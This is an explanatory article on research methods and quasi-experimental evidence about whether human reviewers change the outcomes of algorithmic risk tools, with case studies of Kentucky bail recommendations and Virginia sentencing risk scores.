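# Quasi-experimental evidence on whether human review changes algorithmic decisions

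## What it means for human review to change a decision, and how that is tested

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person sees an algorithm's output and can decide otherwise. Examples include judges setting bail, caseworkers sorting reports of child abuse or planning help for jobseekers, and hospital staff responding when a monitoring system warns that a patient is getting worse. Researchers study human review with volunteers in laboratories and with officials at work. Some of the workplace studies are randomized trials. Others are quasi-experiments, in which an existing administrative arrangement, such as a duty rota or a score cutoff, approximates random assignment.

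In most such systems, a formula turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. A rule may then convert the score into a recommendation, such as "release". An official reads the score, the recommendation or both, and decides. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risks that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature alone, and the judge is free to do either.

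Most risk tools now used in criminal justice appear to rest on older statistical formulas rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60 percent of the US population lived in places where courts used such tools.

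Lawmakers rely on the reviewer to catch harm that other safeguards miss. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. As of December 2026, the article does not yet bind anyone, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, though it left the article's wording unchanged. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, public benefits and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service with public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, faults the act for concentrating on the companies that supply systems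 and so giving too little attention to design and context as causes of over-reliance.

### Three comparisons

A claim that human review "makes a difference" can mean at least three things.

Researchers can measure how much an algorithm changes people's decisions by comparing the decisions they make with and without it. If a judge would release 70 of 100 defendants without seeing a risk score, and 75 of the same 100 after seeing it, then showing the score changed at least five decisions.

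Researchers can also compare human-with-algorithm decisions with algorithm-alone decisions, meaning the results if every recommendation took effect automatically. This comparison measures how much the person changes the tool's results, which is what matters for a safeguard like Article 14. It can give the opposite answer to a comparison with human-alone decisions, which measures how much the tool changes what the person decides. A caseworker who ignores the tool changes many of the results it would have produced alone, but the tool has no effect on the caseworker's decisions. The reverse is true of a caseworker who signs every recommendation unread. Testing the tool's accuracy is not enough either, because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when it serves as advice.

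A decision effect is a change in decisions, and an outcome effect is a change in what then happens to the people they concern. In Dane County, some people who receive cash bail pay it and go home, while some who receive a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or another authority has asked the jail to hold them. A tool could therefore change bail decisions there without changing the number of people in jail by the same amount. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe a similar gap in medicine, where the physician sees the alert but researchers measure the outcome in the patient. A trial may find no benefit even though the prediction was useful, because it reached the physician in an unhelpful form. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total.

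Outcome records are also flawed. Courts see re-arrests rather than crimes, and Liu and colleagues warn that re-arrest reflects reporting practices and heavy policing as well as behaviour. For reasons like this, some researchers study only decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests only whether a different score changes the decision about the same applicant, not whether the score or the admissions reader is right.

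### Why adherence rates cannot show influence

The adherence rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect, but it cannot show whether the tool changed anyone's decision.

Suppose judges' final decisions match the tool's recommendations in 900 of 1,000 cases. If the judges would also have matched it in 900 cases without seeing its recommendations, the tool may have changed no decisions. If they would have matched it in 600, the tool changed at least 300. The court's records would look the same in both scenarios, with 100 overrides.

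The figures are minimums because a tool can also push people away from its advice. Where unaided judges would have matched in 900 cases, the tool might have drawn 100 decisions towards the recommendation and driven another 100 away, which leaves the total at 900. For yes-or-no decisions the limits are these:

| | Unaided judges would match in 900 | Unaided judges would match in 600 |
|---|---|---|
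| Final decisions that match the tool | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Fewest decisions the tool can have changed | 0 | 300 |
| Most decisions the tool can have changed | 200 | 500 |

The Dane County trial supplies the missing match rate without the tool, because the researchers computed the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only some. According to the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5 percent) when the judge saw it and in 659 of 943 (69.9 percent) when the judge did not. Showing the tool raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the adherence rate for cases in which the judge saw the tool, but in the trial's own table that is the rate for cases in which the judge did not.

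If the alternative is to let every recommendation take effect, 100 overrides mean that the reviewer changed exactly 100 results. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this effect is easier to measure than the score's effect on a judge, because researchers can rerun the tool on an old case but can't see what the judge would have decided without the score. By this measure, review changed many decisions in one US city. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) reports that judges there overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

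It is much harder to establish whether reviewers override the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

### Selective labels

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing what would have happened without it, and often there is no record of that. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It arises because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

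Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 people and detains 300. Of the 700 released, 105 miss a court date. If the court had followed the tool's recommendations instead, it would also have released 700 people, 600 of whom the judge released and 100 of whom the judge detained. Of the 600, 60 missed court. The other 100 had no chance to miss court, so the records don't show how many would have. If all 100 had appeared, 60 people would have missed court under the tool alone, compared with 105 under the judge. If none had appeared, 160 would have. The records are consistent with both totals, so they don't show whether the tool alone would have led to fewer missed dates than the judge's decisions did.

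The records cover only one kind of disagreement between the model and the human reviewer. D'Amour ran into this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, repayment data could be used to check it. Where the model favoured a loan that an officer had refused, no loan was made, so there was no repayment data.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why we can't assume that the 100 detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. The detained group is riskier than its scores suggest if the judge detained people because of a fact that the score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo, but not if the judge was tired or reacting to demeanour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe what they call the omitted payoff problem. Judges in many settings weigh punishment and deterrence along with risk, so a judge who jails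 a low-risk person has not necessarily made a bad prediction.

Selective labels do not affect studies of decision effects, because every decision is recorded. For outcome effects, researchers can count missed court dates per 1,000 defendants, with detained people included as zeros. This count is valid, but it means little without the release rate, because it would be zero for a court that detained everyone.

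### Randomized access to the tool

In the benchmark design, researchers compute the recommendation in every case and randomly assign whether the official sees it. The difference in decisions between the two groups is the decision effect of showing the recommendation, and the difference in later events is the outcome effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues set out two conditions that must hold in addition to randomization. First, the tool may affect the later behaviour of the person the decision concerns only through the decision. This condition fails if a judge tells a defendant about the score and the defendant acts differently as a result. Second, a recommendation shown in one case must not alter the decision in another.

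When the conditions hold, the design also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Because chance has made the two groups alike, both contain the same number of people who would appear in court if released, apart from sampling error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people in each group, judges without the tool release 700, of whom 595 appear and 105 do not, while judges with the tool release 750, of whom 630 appear and 120 do not. Judges with the tool released 35 more people who would appear, so needless detentions must have fallen by 35, although the total number in either group remains unknown. Missed court dates rose by 15. Let ℓ be how many times as bad one needless detention is as one missed date, a weight that someone has to choose on grounds other than statistics. The change in total error is then 15 − 35ℓ, so the tool helps whenever ℓ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

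The trial can give only a range for the comparison with the algorithm alone, because a judge reviewed every defendant's case. The width of that range depends on the defendants whom a judge detained but who would have been released under the tool's advice, like the 100 in the bail example. Researchers could add a group in which the recommendation takes effect without review, but the law may well forbid this in a bail court.

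The comparison typically fails because people learn from the tool. After two hundred alerts, a doctor may know what triggers them and apply that knowledge to patients for whom the trial hides the alert. The comparison then understates the tool's influence. Or the doctor may have tired of alerts and begun to dismiss them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They distinguish the immediate effect of seeing the tool for the first time from a habituation effect, the further change that comes with long use. The two add up to the global effect, the difference between using the tool in every case and never using it. A fourth effect, the skilling effect, measures how people decide after they lose a tool they had grown used to. To estimate all four, they propose randomizing decision-makers instead of cases,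 with some people starting to use the tool late and others stopping early. This design makes the estimates less biased but less precise.

Trials cost money, and officials may have ethical objections to them, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary records and is uneven in quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85), but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Better quasi-experiments need a source of near-random variation, and the source researchers find determines which comparison they can make.

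### Quasi-random assignment

Some courts assign cases to judges by rota or booking system. Over time, each judge therefore receives a comparable mix of cases, so differences in results come from the judges rather than the defendants.

Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 105 of them (15 percent) miss court. A lenient judge with an equivalent caseload releases 800, and 136 of them miss court. The extra 100 releases brought 31 extra missed dates, so about 31 percent of the people whom the lenient judge released but the strict judge would have detained miss court, roughly twice the rate among the strict judge's releases. These are marginal cases, in which a different reviewer could change the decision.

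Besides a fair rota, the calculation requires two assumptions. First, the judge must affect missed court dates only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders more supervision, the 31 percent partly reflects the supervision. Second, the lenient judge must release almost everyone the strict judge would release, plus some others. If the two release substantially different people, the 31 percent doesn't describe any actual group. In practice, the rota may not be fair, for instance where a court sends violent charges to particular judges or lawyers manage to pick their day. Comparing judges also reveals nothing about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulated that group's behaviour under a range of assumptions.

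If every judge on the rota sees the same tool, the design cannot show whether seeing it changes decisions. It can address how judges using the algorithm compare with the algorithm alone, because it helps to estimate the missing outcomes of people whom judges detained against the recommendation. That estimate requires extrapolating from one judge's cases to another's. The design can also measure how detention itself affects outcomes in marginal cases.

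### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

Counties rarely all adopt a tool at the same time, so those that have adopted it can be compared with those that haven't yet. Suppose release rates rise from 50 to 58 percent in counties that have just adopted a tool, and from 52 to 55 percent over the same months in counties still waiting for it. The difference-in-differences estimate is the 8-point change minus the 3-point change, or 5 points.

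That figure is right only if the adopting and waiting counties would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Researchers check whether the trends were parallel before adoption, which is reassuring but does not prove they would have stayed that way. Liu and colleagues regard such designs as particularly sensitive to their statistical assumptions, since they usually involve no randomization. A common problem is that counties adopt the tool alongside other changes. A county that buys a risk score may also be electing a reforming prosecutor or rewriting its bail rules, and the estimate then includes the effects of those changes. Staggered adoption dates give some protection, because another change could explain the result only if it followed the same timetable across sites. But they can also bias the estimate if the analysis compares late adopters with early adopters whose staff are still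 adjusting to the tool.

Rollouts can be used to estimate how decisions and outcomes across whole offices differ when people work with an algorithm rather than alone. The estimate combines the effect of the tool with that of the training and instructions that came with it. Staff at an adopting site use the tool all the time, so the estimate also includes the effect of getting used to it, which is an advantage over trials that randomize case by case. A rollout that gives every site a human reviewer cannot show what the reviewer adds, because the algorithm does not act alone at any site.

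### Regression discontinuity

Recommendations often change at a cutoff score. If a score of 14 produces "release" and 15 produces "detain", people with those scores are nearly alike, but officials receive opposite advice about them. Suppose release rates fall by about two percentage points with each additional point on the scale, but by twelve between 14 and 15. The extra ten percentage points are the effect of the changed recommendation.

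Comparing cases just above and just below a score cutoff relies on the assumption that nothing else changes abruptly there. This assumption fails if the same score also triggers a second hearing or closer supervision, or if the official who fills in the score sheet can adjust an answer to get the preferred advice. A suspicious pile-up of cases on one side of the cutoff is the usual sign of such adjustment. Coarse scales also make the comparison difficult because people one level apart may differ a good deal. Two of the scores in the Public Safety Assessment, for example, have only six levels.

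The design shows how much a recommendation changes officials' decisions, but only near the cutoff and only among officials who already have the tool. It doesn't show how their decisions would differ without the tool, because judges on both sides of the cutoff have seen a score. The design can also estimate effects on outcomes that are defined for everyone, such as employment or death within a year, but not on missed court dates among released defendants, because the recommendation affects who is released.

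The size of the jump also indicates how much the recommendation affects judges' decisions. If the algorithm decided alone, the release rate would fall from 100 percent to zero at the cutoff. If the rate falls by only ten percentage points, and no judge reacts to a recommendation by doing the opposite, then about 90 in 100 people at the cutoff would receive the same decision whichever recommendation the judge saw.

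## Kentucky: bail judges given scores, then recommendations

Decision-makers usually see a risk score and the recommendation based on it together, so researchers can't easily tell which one changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately. Bail judges there had access to risk scores for years before June 2011, when a state law attached a recommendation to most scores. A few years later, the state began releasing some people by rule, with no judge involved.

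### The score and the 2011 law

After police book someone into a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the person and calculates the score. Within 24 hours the officer describes the person and the alleged offence to a judge, usually by phone, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call. The judge can allow release without payment or require money bail, which the defendant must post before leaving jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't raise the money themselves or through someone they know stay in jail.

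*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes the score Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. State staff built it from Kentucky court records to predict whether a released person would miss court or be rearrested. An officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, more than twice as many as any other answer. A past conviction for felony escape added 3. Prior misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address added 2 each.

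A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. For example, a person arrested while another case was pending, with a misdemeanour record, a drug history and no verified address, would score 13, or moderate risk. A prior felony conviction would add one point and make the same person high risk. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

The new law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of substantial growth in Kentucky's jail and prison population. It made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, and gave no recommendation for people at high risk. It also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. A judge who wanted money bail for a low-risk defendant only had to give the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

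The recommendation nevertheless differed greatly from what judges were doing. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores below 4, not 14. The state chose the cutoff of 14 because it wanted fewer people to face money bail, not because the score's statistics required it.

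### A jump that faded

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compares bail before and after the law, using records of more than one million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk, according to The Intercept (2020). The share released before trial on any terms rose much less, from 63 percent to 67 percent. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report these figures for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while Stevenson's article gives the same figures for all defendants, but the two groups largely overlap.

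The law changed judges' decisions about money bail more than it changed whether defendants were released (13 points versus 4). If nothing else changed, about nine of every 13 people whom the law spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

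By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the modest initial increase in release without bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The overall release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

The cause of these changes is hard to isolate with a before-and-after comparison, because the law took effect statewide at once, leaving no county for comparison. The bill, about 150 pages long, also made other changes, such as directing police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If that kept the mildest cases out of jail, the people who remained were harder to release, and the raw figures would understate the law's effect on judges. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because in July 2013 Kentucky replaced its score with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool later tested in Dane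 County.

Judges also varied widely around the statewide averages. Stevenson and Doleac found that some Kentucky judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37 percent, overriding the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of these cases. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar spread among sentencing judges in Virginia. In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommendations far more often than the recommendations changed their decisions.

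Stevenson found that, with more defendants released, missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose after the law. The reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once the analysis accounted for differing trends across regions of the state.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson's evaluation measures the combined effect of everything that changed in June 2011. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using first bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013, when the score's formula did not change. The analysis excludes offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests. The paper gives the number of cases as about 131,000 in its text and 142,466 in its main table.

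Albright first uses a difference-in-differences comparison between low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation in June 2011, and high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, rose by 15 to 16 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, an increase of about 50 percent on a starting rate of 31 percent. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the law, although the study has less than three months of data from that period.

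High-risk defendants are very different from low-risk ones, so Albright next looks only at cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. Two other things change at the cutoff along with the recommendation, so an ordinary regression discontinuity would not isolate the recommendation's effect. Above the cutoff, the judge hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumps from around 40 percent to 60 percent, because that conviction is often what pushes the total score over the cutoff.

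Both of those differences existed before June 2011, when there was no recommendation, and the jump in lenient bail at the cutoff was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, or about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate among defendants who scored 14. This method, called a difference in discontinuities, allows defendants on either side of the cutoff to differ, as long as those differences stayed the same when the law took effect.

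The remaining difficulty is that some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made it compulsory, in which case both the level and the recommendation would have been new to them. Albright estimates how common this was from the lower cutoff, between scores of 5 and 6, where the risk level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

| Cutoff | What the judge hears change | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
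|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | Risk level; after June 2011, also the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The jump at the lower cutoff grew from 7.9 points before the law to 9.9 after. It should not have grown if every judge had already been using the levels, so the increase suggests that judges used them in about 80 percent of the earlier cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). In the other 20 percent, part of the apparent effect of the recommendation came from hearing the level for the first time.

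The size of that part depends on L, the strength of judges' reaction to hearing "high" instead of "moderate". Before the law, 80 percent of L plus the effect of the extra felony convictions added up to 6.5 points. If those convictions never made judges more lenient, L can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The effect of the recommendation is 6.2 − 0.2L, so it lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Relative to the 16 percent rate just above the cutoff, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Earlier drafts gave higher figures, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article based on one of those drafts, reports 50 percent.

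The range of 30 to 40 percent is less precise than it looks, because it allows for uncertainty about L but not for sampling error, and the estimates from the short period before the law are noisy. The 80 percent figure is also an estimate. If judges had used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the lower limit would be about zero. The calculation also assumes that once judges who had ignored the levels had to hear them, they reacted in the same way as judges who had always used them.

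A separate check also suggests that the recommendation mattered. Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. They had no criminal record and no missed court dates, so judges learned almost nothing new from the words "low risk". Yet the rate of lenient bail for this group, initially 66 percent, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

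Judges still overrode the recommendation often, even though it increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent. Just below the cutoff, they gave lenient bail in about 29 percent of cases after the law, so they rejected the recommendation roughly seven times in ten. If the recommendation never led a judge to set stricter bail, an effect of about six percentage points means that about 94 of every 100 defendants at the cutoff would have received the same kind of bail with or without it.

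### Protection from blame, or the force of law?

Albright argues that a recommendation can sway a judge who already knows the risk level because it protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, people can see that the judge made a mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for a bad outcome. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay.

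In this argument, the judge requires money bail when p × M is greater than q × D. Here p is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and M is how much the judge wants to avoid that outcome. Similarly, q is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and D is how much the judge wants to avoid detaining someone.

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 2 and M is 10. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If the recommendation reduces M to 8, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent, and defendants with risks between the two figures go free without paying, even though the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed. If recommendations worked only by giving judges information, judges who already knew the risk level would have had no reason to change their decisions. The rise in lenient bail among people with a score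 of zero is therefore hard to explain by information alone.

Even with information ruled out, something other than blame could have been the cause. In the example, the threshold would also rise to 12.5 percent if M stayed at 10 and D rose from 2 to 2.5, which might happen if the legislature had persuaded judges to take needless detention more seriously. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was the law. The legal presumption and the recommendation began on the same day, covered the same defendants and stopped at the same score, so Albright's comparisons cannot separate their effects. The comparisons also cannot separate either effect from that of the small inconvenience of having to state a reason.

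The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. They may have been trying to avoid blame or simply describing a legal duty. The clearer example is from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Kentucky's judges have reason to worry about such criticism because they are elected. In an undated abstract of the paper, Albright makes the broader claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include consequences other than blame.

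The reform's effect later faded as judges returned to money bail, although the presumption still applied and could still have shielded them from blame. This does not settle the matter, since judges may have noticed the law when it was new and then learned that departing from it had few consequences. A better test would compare recommendations that have legal force with otherwise identical ones that don't, or would vary how fully judges must explain an override. Changes to defaults in immigration detention and hospital ordering raise the same question.

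### Overrides by race

In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The April 2025 paper does not include this comparison.

Judges usually made these decisions by phone, but they could often learn a defendant's race because it appeared on the court's forms at the time, and a name and county could suggest it. But defendants with the same score can differ in ways that the score omits, such as the details of the alleged incident. They may also live in counties whose judges treat everyone more harshly. Stevenson found that accounting for regional trends removed any effect of the reform on racial disparities in detention, which shows how much geography can matter. The difference in overrides therefore shows that Black and white defendants with the same score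 did not benefit equally from the recommendation, but not that individual judges treated otherwise identical people differently.

### Release without a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a program called Administrative Release, which allowed pretrial officers to release some people without calling a judge. To qualify under the 2017 rules, a person had to face only certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance, and score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21 percent of cases met all the conditions. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compares these cases with ineligible ones in the same county, before and after the program began, across 99 of the state's 120 counties.

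Kentucky judges had risk scores before the program started, and a fixed rule based partly on a score then replaced their decisions. Comparing the two periods is close to comparing judges who use an algorithm with an algorithm alone, which a trial in a bail court can rarely do.

Before the rule took effect, judges released 19.8 percent of eligible people on recognizance, meaning with no financial condition. The program raised that share by 50.5 percentage points. Many of these people would otherwise have received unsecured bail, which requires payment only if the person misses court or is rearrested. The change in money bail is a better measure for comparing the program with the 2011 law. The program reduced the use of money bail by 20.6 points from 32.9 percent of eligible cases, a drop of almost two-thirds. The 2011 recommendation had reduced money bail by less than a quarter among low-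 and moderate-risk defendants, though that group included people with more serious charges.

Eligible people spent about 42 percent fewer hours in jail, partly because nobody had to wait for a judge. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points from 10.7 percent. The estimated rise in rearrests was 0.7 points from 8.4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. Albright inferred eligibility from charges and scores because the records do not mark it. The records also include only rearrests within Kentucky.

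The harm came mainly from dropping money bail. Replacing unsecured bail with automatic release had minimal effects on missed court dates and rearrests. Among people no longer required to pay money bail, 47 percent left jail within a day but would not have otherwise. Of those who would have appeared in court under money bail, 12 percent missed a date without it.

Some people probably missed those dates because they no longer had money at stake, rather than because they were out of jail. If release alone explained the increase, the newly released would have had to miss court more than 70 percent of the time. The same effect may help explain why missed court dates rose after the 2011 law even though few additional people left jail. It also weakens studies that compare strict and lenient judges, because many of them assume it doesn't exist.

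The judges whom the program bypassed had some ability to identify lower-risk people. Albright estimates that people released on recognizance only because of the program were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges had already been releasing that way. But for most of the first group, money or unsecured bail would have made no difference to whether they appeared. About 6.5 percent missed court because they were spared these conditions.

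Kentucky has kept the arrangement. The state's Supreme Court expanded it in April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020). According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*, officers now take a case to a judge only if the person does not qualify for release before arraignment, the first formal court hearing.

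## Virginia: risk scores at felony sentencing

Bail decisions depend largely on what a person may do before trial, but a felony sentence also has to fit the crime. A sentencing judge may therefore accept that a risk score is accurate and still reject the advice that comes with it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies sentencing with risk scores in Virginia, where courts statewide began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in July 2002. A 2019 draft of the paper describes the tool in detail, but some of the draft's estimates differ from the published ones.

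### The score and the recommendation

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and chose to select them with a risk score. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, Virginia was the first state to do so.

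The state's sentencing commission built the score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, to predict who would have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having been locked up as an adult five or more times.

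The commission chose a cutoff meant to capture the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest risk. Only people facing jail or prison for a drug, theft or fraud offence, with no violent convictions, were eligible. If an eligible person scored below the cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This alternative, called diversion, meant probation or another sentence without custody for someone facing up to 12 months in jail under the ordinary guidelines. For someone facing a longer prison term, it could also mean a shorter stay in jail. Above the cutoff, the tool made no recommendation and the ordinary guidelines applied.

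Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The tick meant that diversion also counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could follow or ignore the advice without giving a reason. The courts have protected that discretion. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 appeal over a recommended sentence that a risk score had lengthened. Virginia's Court of Appeals held that the trial judge had full discretion over the recommendation, and did not examine how heavily the judge had relied on the score.

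### How the study isolates the tool's effect

Stevenson and Doleac use a regression discontinuity to test whether the tick changed sentences, comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The sample is the 9,404 people who received scores in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the tool's first two years, but the estimate depends on those near the cutoff. In their draft, they find no sudden change at the cutoff in age, race, gender, record or guideline sentence, which suggests that officials rarely adjusted an answer to move someone to the other side. But many scores fall on multiples of three, so a suspicious cluster on one side of the cutoff would be hard to detect.

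Stevenson and Doleac use difference-in-differences on 64,675 felony cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004 to estimate how courts would have sentenced without the tool. They compare the change in sentences for people eligible for scoring with the change for people who were ineligible, mostly because of their offence or a violent record. In the draft, they report similar trends in the two groups before adoption and find no other sentencing change at the time that applied only to eligible cases.

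About 30 percent of the people who appeared eligible never received a score, which makes any effect on the whole eligible group look smaller. Most felony convictions in Virginia also come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor negotiated after seeing the score. Part of the apparent effect on judges is therefore an effect on prosecutors.

### Sentences moved, but totals did not

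According to the published article's online appendix, people just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer than people just below it (standard error 0.8 months), and the average sentence was 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). The gap is proportionally about the same as the 23 percent in the draft, but the published estimate is less precise. In the draft, people just above the cutoff were also six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

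Sentences also changed for people far from the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac had no scores for people sentenced before the statewide launch, so they predicted them from other facts in the case records. After adoption, the link between predicted risk and sentence length became about 30 percent stronger. In the draft, sentences rose by roughly 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by 7 percent for the least risky fifth.

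Judges nevertheless overrode most of the recommendations. They diverted 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion and 16 percent of the others. Some judges may have had nowhere to send people. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, a survey of Virginia judges, strong majorities agreed that sentencing eligible offenders should take account of the risk of reoffending, but also called the local alternatives to prison "inadequate at best".

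The tool was supposed to reduce the number of people in jail or prison, but it did not. Before adoption, nearly four in five eligible defendants were incarcerated. The published estimate is that adoption raised this share by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.8, so the data are consistent with no change but not with a fall of more than about 0.7 points. Average sentences rose by about 4 percent, which could also be due to chance.

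If people with a tick were treated more leniently and the total stayed the same, people without one must have been treated more harshly, which nothing in the policy required. Judges seem to have read the missing tick as a warning, although it meant only that the ordinary guidelines applied.

The draft found the opposite pattern for a separate sex-offender score, which Virginia introduced in 2001 to permit longer sentences for people at higher risk. People who scored just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it. But average sentences for people convicted of rape fell by about 24 percent after the score was adopted, because leniency toward people with low scores outweighed severity toward the rest. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score would help them defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffended, which is the same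 protection from blame that Albright proposed for Kentucky. The published appendix covers only the nonviolent tool, and Stevenson's CV lists a separate article on the sex-offender score.

Longer sentences for riskier people and shorter ones for the rest should have reduced crime even with the same number in custody. The published estimate is a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, with a standard error of 0.5. The draft's estimate was about one point and statistically significant. When the three years start at release instead of at sentencing, the published estimate is a significant rise of 1.6 points. That is one of six time windows in the appendix, so it is weak evidence of harm, but none of the six shows a significant fall.

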